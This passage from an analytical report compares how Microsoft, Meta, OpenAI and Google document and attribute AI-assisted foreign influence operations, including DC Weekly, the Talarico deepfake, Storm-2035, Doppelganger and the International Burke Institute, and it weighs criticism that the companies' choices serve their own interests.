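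After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier earlier period as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had made other changes at the same time, such as hiring more staff.

The articles also covered a wider mix of subjects. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

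H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as the article is spread more evenly over several topics. The average rose about 55 percent, from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures the mix within individual articles, so it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole became more varied. But the site's sources did become broader, because AI could translate Russian articles and give mainstream ones the slant the operators wanted.

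To test persuasion, the researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 American adults. Participants read an article and rated how far they agreed with its main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement compared with a baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also not significant.

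This is better evidence for the companies' view of production than any they have published. It also suggests that the site could publish far more without a noticeable loss of quality. If each article had as many readers as before, the site's total influence would have grown even though no single article was more persuasive. But Wack and colleagues did not measure the site's readership, and their participants read the articles because they were taking a survey.

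DC Weekly's best-known success also does not show whether AI increased the site's reach. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false story that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The site's operators had carefully crafted that story, while the AI-written articles probably served mostly to make the site look like a real news outlet. AI may have helped the story spread by making its source more believable, but the study could not measure this.

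### The Talarico video

The fake video about James Talarico in October 2026 is harder to reconcile with the companies' cautious view, because it was probably AI-generated and many people saw it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers at Graphika and elsewhere linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the staged Harris video of 2024. The speaker claimed to be a former student of Talarico's, but Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported on October 21 that the man he claimed to be had told fact-checkers it was not him.

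The view count shows that AI-made material can reach a large audience, but not that AI was the reason. Storm-1516's earlier Harris video also drew a large audience, with no reported use of AI. The comparison is rough because a presidential race attracts more attention than a Senate race. Still, the group already knew how to find an audience, and AI may mainly have saved it from hiring an actor.

AI's role in spreading the claim was newer. Nearly 24 hours after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation when asked about it. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the accusation. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post".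 It is not clear that Storm-1516 planned this. The chatbots may have picked up the claim when little reliable reporting contradicted it.

Chatbots do not always fail this way. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. All the chatbots and Google's AI Overview corrected the false premise. The chatbots probably had plenty of accurate reporting to draw on, because the attack took place in June and NPR published its results in late August. They had less than a day's worth of reporting on the Talarico video.

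The two tests suggest that the risk is greatest in the first hours after a false claim appears, which is when a late smear could do the most damage in an election. NewsGuard tested what the chatbots answered but did not measure how many voters asked them.

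## Where the reports differ on who is responsible and what matters most

The four companies seldom contradict each other about who runs an operation. Many apparent disagreements arise because the companies use different names for the same operators or attribute operations with different degrees of specificity. One company may name a country, another a contractor and another a state agency. The companies differ more in which operations they choose to investigate and publicize.

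### Matching the names

Microsoft gives influence groups names ending in "Flood" and uses "Storm" with a number for groups it is still working to identify. OpenAI and Meta often keep names that other researchers already use.

| Microsoft's name | Names elsewhere | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-1376, later Taizi Flood | Spamouflage (OpenAI, Meta); Dragonbridge (Google) | Same network |
| Ruza Flood | Doppelganger (OpenAI, Meta) | Same core operation; Meta also follows its offshoots |
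| Storm-2035 | Storm-2035 (OpenAI); part of Endless Mayfly (Meta) | Partial; Endless Mayfly is larger and older |
| Storm-1841 | Rybar (OpenAI) | Same group; OpenAI's "Fish Food" case covers part of its work |

In its August 2024 election report, Microsoft lists Spamouflage, Doppelganger and Rybar as other names for groups it tracks. OpenAI treats Spamouflage and Dragonbridge as one network.

Two companies can use the same name for an operation but disagree about which accounts belong to it. MTAC tracked Taizi Flood separately from Storm-1852, a Chinese group whose short videos mocked President Biden. Some of those videos got hundreds of thousands of views, far more than Taizi Flood's campaigns. A company that counted both groups as Spamouflage would conclude that Spamouflage had become better at finding an audience.

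### Storm-2035

On August 9, 2024, Microsoft exposed Storm-2035 as an Iranian network of four websites posing as news outlets. One site, Nio Thinker, targeted liberal readers and insulted Donald Trump, while another, Savannah Time, claimed to be a conservative local paper. Code on the sites suggested that the operators used AI tools to reword articles stolen from US publications. The sites were part of a four-language campaign dating back to at least 2020. Microsoft did not name a company or agency behind the campaign.

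Before the 2022 midterm elections, Google's Mandiant had already identified one of the sites, EvenPolitics, as an outlet that supported Iranian interests, and CyberScoop reported that the site was copying articles from Business Insider, The Guardian and others.

A week after Microsoft's report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) announced that the company had banned the group's ChatGPT accounts, and credited information from Microsoft. The group had used the accounts to write articles for five websites and comments for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. Microsoft had seen no significant promotion of the websites on social media. OpenAI could link the websites to the social media accounts because it had the prompts used to write for both.

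OpenAI's October follow-up, *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), reports that Meta identified an Instagram account posing as a supporter of Scottish independence as part of an Iranian network it had removed in December 2022. One operator asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that exposure by Microsoft proved Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's, so being named can have some value to operators.

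In May 2025, Meta reported another network with unspecified "links" to Storm-2035, which it had removed after a tip from Google. The network was aimed at Azeri speakers in Azerbaijan and Turkey. The next month, OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) described the group's return to ChatGPT, now with posts only on X. OpenAI called the operation "likely" Iranian-linked, which was slightly more cautious than its wording the year before.

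Later that year, Meta went much further in its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report*, which attributed a campaign known as Endless Mayfly to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM). The US government has sanctioned IUVM, a propaganda group, as owned or controlled by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Meta traces the campaign from a network it removed in 2018 to activity aimed at the 2024 US election, for which it cites the Microsoft and OpenAI reports on Storm-2035. Its attribution to IUVM therefore covers Storm-2035, although Meta does not use that name in its account of the campaign.

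Meta's technical evidence is fairly strong. Many of the websites moved to new servers at the same time in early 2024. Recent sites also shared a rare combination of analytics tags, plugins and page footers, which Meta traced to an Iranian web designer who had run a core part of the 2018 network. Meta also found a technical connection between this designer and the sites aimed at the 2024 election. A copycat would be unlikely to reproduce all of this by accident. But a web designer can have several clients, so the final step of attributing the sites to IUVM depends on other evidence, which Meta describes only in general terms.

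OpenAI had reported on IUVM in May 2024, three months before it dealt with Storm-2035, and presented them as separate operations. If Meta is right, both were branches of a single operation. Microsoft and OpenAI did not have to retract anything, because they had named only a country as responsible.

### Doppelganger

Meta also gives the most specific account of Doppelganger. In 2022, it named the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian IT and public relations company. The US Department of Justice has since attributed the operation's early infrastructure to SDA, the company Structura, and ANO Dialog, a state-linked organization that Moscow's city government founded in 2019.

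Microsoft's August 2024 report names neither company and mentions Ruza Flood mainly to note that the group had not distributed significant US election content since April. OpenAI's May 2024 report describes how the operators used ChatGPT to write comments and translate articles. Neither report conflicts with Meta's, because both mostly cover what the operators did rather than who employed them.

By August 2026, Meta was describing a growing role for ANO Dialog. Doppelganger's daily activity on Meta's platforms had stopped suddenly in late January and resumed in March with ads aimed at Hungary. Meanwhile, SDA and ANO Dialog were running smaller campaigns with different methods. One SDA network promoted imitation local news brands such as "Pulse Media UA" and had about 1,300 Page followers. ANO Dialog ran the campaign in Armenia and, with a Russian public relations firm, the surveys about Kirill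 Dmitriev.

Meta supports the connection between ANO Dialog and Doppelganger with its own observations that both outsourced work to the same contractor and sent readers through similar chains of web redirects. This would be weak evidence by itself, because contractors have many clients and redirects are a common trick. The Justice Department's finding makes it considerably more convincing.

The new campaigns also make "Doppelganger" a less precise name. It can refer to the imitation news sites and mass advertising, which would exclude the Armenian campaign, or to the people who run them, which would arguably include it. Meta calls the new campaigns "offshoots", so a fall in the number of Doppelganger ads would not show that the operators were doing less.

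### Contractors, freelancers and clients

In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta both exposed an influence operation and attributed it to STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel, but neither identified a client who had paid for the work. Microsoft's August 2024 election report, which covers Russia, Iran and China, does not mention STOIC.

Operators can be even further removed from the client. In 2025, Meta removed a network aimed at sub-Saharan Africa whose Pages had about 621,400 followers. The Pages were run by local social media managers, some of whom advertised their services on freelance sites. They placed nearly identical ads within about two days of each other, with the same disguised spellings, such as "4ng0la". Meta inferred that a central source was instructing them, likely on behalf of people in Russia. It thought most of the freelancers probably did not know this.

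Meta's labels for where a network "originates" can mislead. Its August 2026 report lists one network under France and Spain, where its freelancers were, although Meta believes they were likely working for Russians. The report lists another network, which promoted support for Ukraine's military, under Ukraine and Bulgaria. Meta linked that network to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria, which is not evidence that Ukraine's government was involved.

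### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI and Meta give quite different impressions of the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank they exposed in August 2026, largely because they looked at different parts of it.

OpenAI began with the prompts, in which operators writing in Russian asked ChatGPT for posts promoting the institute's articles and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI then found the posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. One operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, France, the US and other countries, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' posts. Outsiders could have noticed that some of these channels shared the institute's material, but OpenAI could use the prompts to tie the channels to a particular user.

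ChatGPT had not written the articles on the institute's website, so OpenAI had to rely on ordinary research to investigate them. It found copied articles and one on migration credited to an Australian professor of food science. Another article called a former German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the text was probably machine-translated from one of them. The mistake doesn't show who the author worked for.

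Meta examined the accounts after a tip from OpenAI. Besides the synthetic personas and the ads, it found that the operators had posted fake papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. Meta treated the network as a leading example of AI use, whereas OpenAI described AI as only a supporting tool.

Both descriptions can be right, because the operators may have made the personas' faces and videos with another company's software.

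Meta and OpenAI also give different evidence about the audience. Meta's count of at most about 400 followers suggests the campaign failed, but a single Telegram channel with 10,000 followers would have at least 25 times as many. Meta's figures therefore do not refute OpenAI's category three rating. OpenAI does not say how many of the Telegram followers were real people, so the Telegram figures do not prove the rating either.

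OpenAI concluded that the ChatGPT accounts "very likely originated in Russia", and Meta found links to "actors in Russia". Neither named a company or agency. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia; they may have been hired, deceived or more closely involved. Meta's case study does not mention them.

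### What each company emphasizes

Microsoft focuses on a few governments and on operations that combine hacking with influence. The state-threat chapter of its 2025 Digital Defense Report covers China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. In August 2024, Microsoft reported that Mint Sandstorm, a group run by the intelligence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, had hacked a former adviser's email account and used it to send a malicious link to a senior official on a US presidential campaign. It was unclear at the time whether the hackers wanted to leak documents or only to gather intelligence, but the attempt mattered for the election in either case.

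This emphasis affects how much Microsoft can say about who is responsible. An appendix to the same report lists six Iranian groups. Microsoft links four of them to the IRGC, and each of those four had carried out or attempted break-ins or had a record of combining cyberattacks with influence operations. It describes the other two as running influence-only operations and gives their affiliation as "unknown", though for one it cites Meta's attribution to a named Iranian IT company. Microsoft seems to identify agencies with the help of evidence from break-ins, whereas Meta can use evidence from accounts to trace a group to a company.

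Meta's coverage is broader. It has removed 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China, but has traced networks to 81 countries in all. Its March 2026 report includes a long study of domestic activity in Pakistan. In early 2025, Meta removed a Romanian network aimed at Romanians that had spent about $177,000 on ads, more than three times the combined spending it reported for its nine case studies of August 2026. Microsoft's election reports contain little about domestic operations or hired firms. In CSET's *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, Josh Goldstein rates some of Meta's attributions among the strongest in the field and argues that the public should know when politicians or marketing firms take part in debates deceptively.

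OpenAI has paid particular attention to Chinese repression. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the status report and found it on several platforms, but none of the YouTube videos with the hashtag had more than four views.

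The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, including forging documents, impersonating US officials and targeting dissidents' families. View counts are a poor measure of the harm from targeted harassment. The staff numbers come from one user's reports and may be inflated. But the user's activity also led OpenAI to a website it had already connected to Spamouflage, an operation Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. That link gives Meta's attribution some support from a different kind of evidence.

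MTAC and OpenAI both name Rybar, a Russian collective of military bloggers, but they emphasize different activities because they had different evidence. MTAC could see Rybar's public posts and concentrated on its "TEXASvsUSA" accounts, which published an AI-generated video of immigrant zombies gathering at the US border. OpenAI could see business documents, including a list of services for unnamed clients and a proposal for election interference, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these plans.

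In one case, OpenAI argued that which account posts a message matters more than the use of AI. It traced six tweets to a single prompt. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

Google gives more space to hacking than to influence operations, as in its May 2026 AI Threat Tracker. Its investigators still follow influence operations closely enough to pass leads to others, as the tip about the Azeri-language network shows.

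### The charge of self-interest

These choices all suit the companies to some extent. Microsoft sells security software, so hacking is a natural subject for it, and Meta's conclusion that its defenses still work reflects well on the company. OpenAI has faced the most direct criticism, over its June 2026 report on campaigns about AI.

The OpenAI report covers two sets of ChatGPT accounts likely run from China. The users of one set posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The users of the other set attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Their vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify their institution.

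OpenAI linked the second set to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI relied on public behavior to make the link. The accounts reposted and amplified the campaign's posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. This behavior makes coordination plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a match between a prompt and a post.

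OpenAI called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" when it announced the report. TechSpot observed that a skeptic would expect OpenAI to portray opposition to data centers as a Chinese campaign, and that electricity prices really had risen near some of the centers. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the findings to encourage Republicans and supporters of AI who were already blaming foreign meddling (*OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes on AI*). Wealthy investors had also been blaming foreign meddling, but could not link their projects' opponents to China, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

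Public opposition to data centers is much too large for these posts to explain. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* cites a poll in which more than half of Americans supported a moratorium on building them, and experts who thought any foreign interference was probably just adding to existing tensions. OpenAI's findings are compatible with this, since it wrote that the operators were exploiting existing concerns and gave the activity the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale. The criticism is therefore stronger against OpenAI's choice of subject and framing than against its facts. The choice of subject is not clear evidence of bias either, because OpenAI also published a separate report on the Burke Institute, which had nothing to do with AI policy.

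The companies' best reply to suspicions of this kind is that outsiders can check some of their work. Meta posts website addresses and other technical traces on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data, and OpenAI listed the five Storm-2035 domains. Researchers can use these to look for shared servers or copied articles, but they can't check the prompts, logins or payments that often support an attribution. Meta also warns that sharing an operation's links does not prove that an account belongs to the operation.

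This reply is weaker for the June report, which has screenshots but no list of accounts. X appears to have suspended the accounts that made the false claims about ChatGPT, so outsiders would have trouble checking the part of the report where OpenAI was the target. Published traces also can't show which cases a company decided to leave out. Comparing the companies' reports can reveal some of these omissions, but not an operation that all four missed or chose not to publish.
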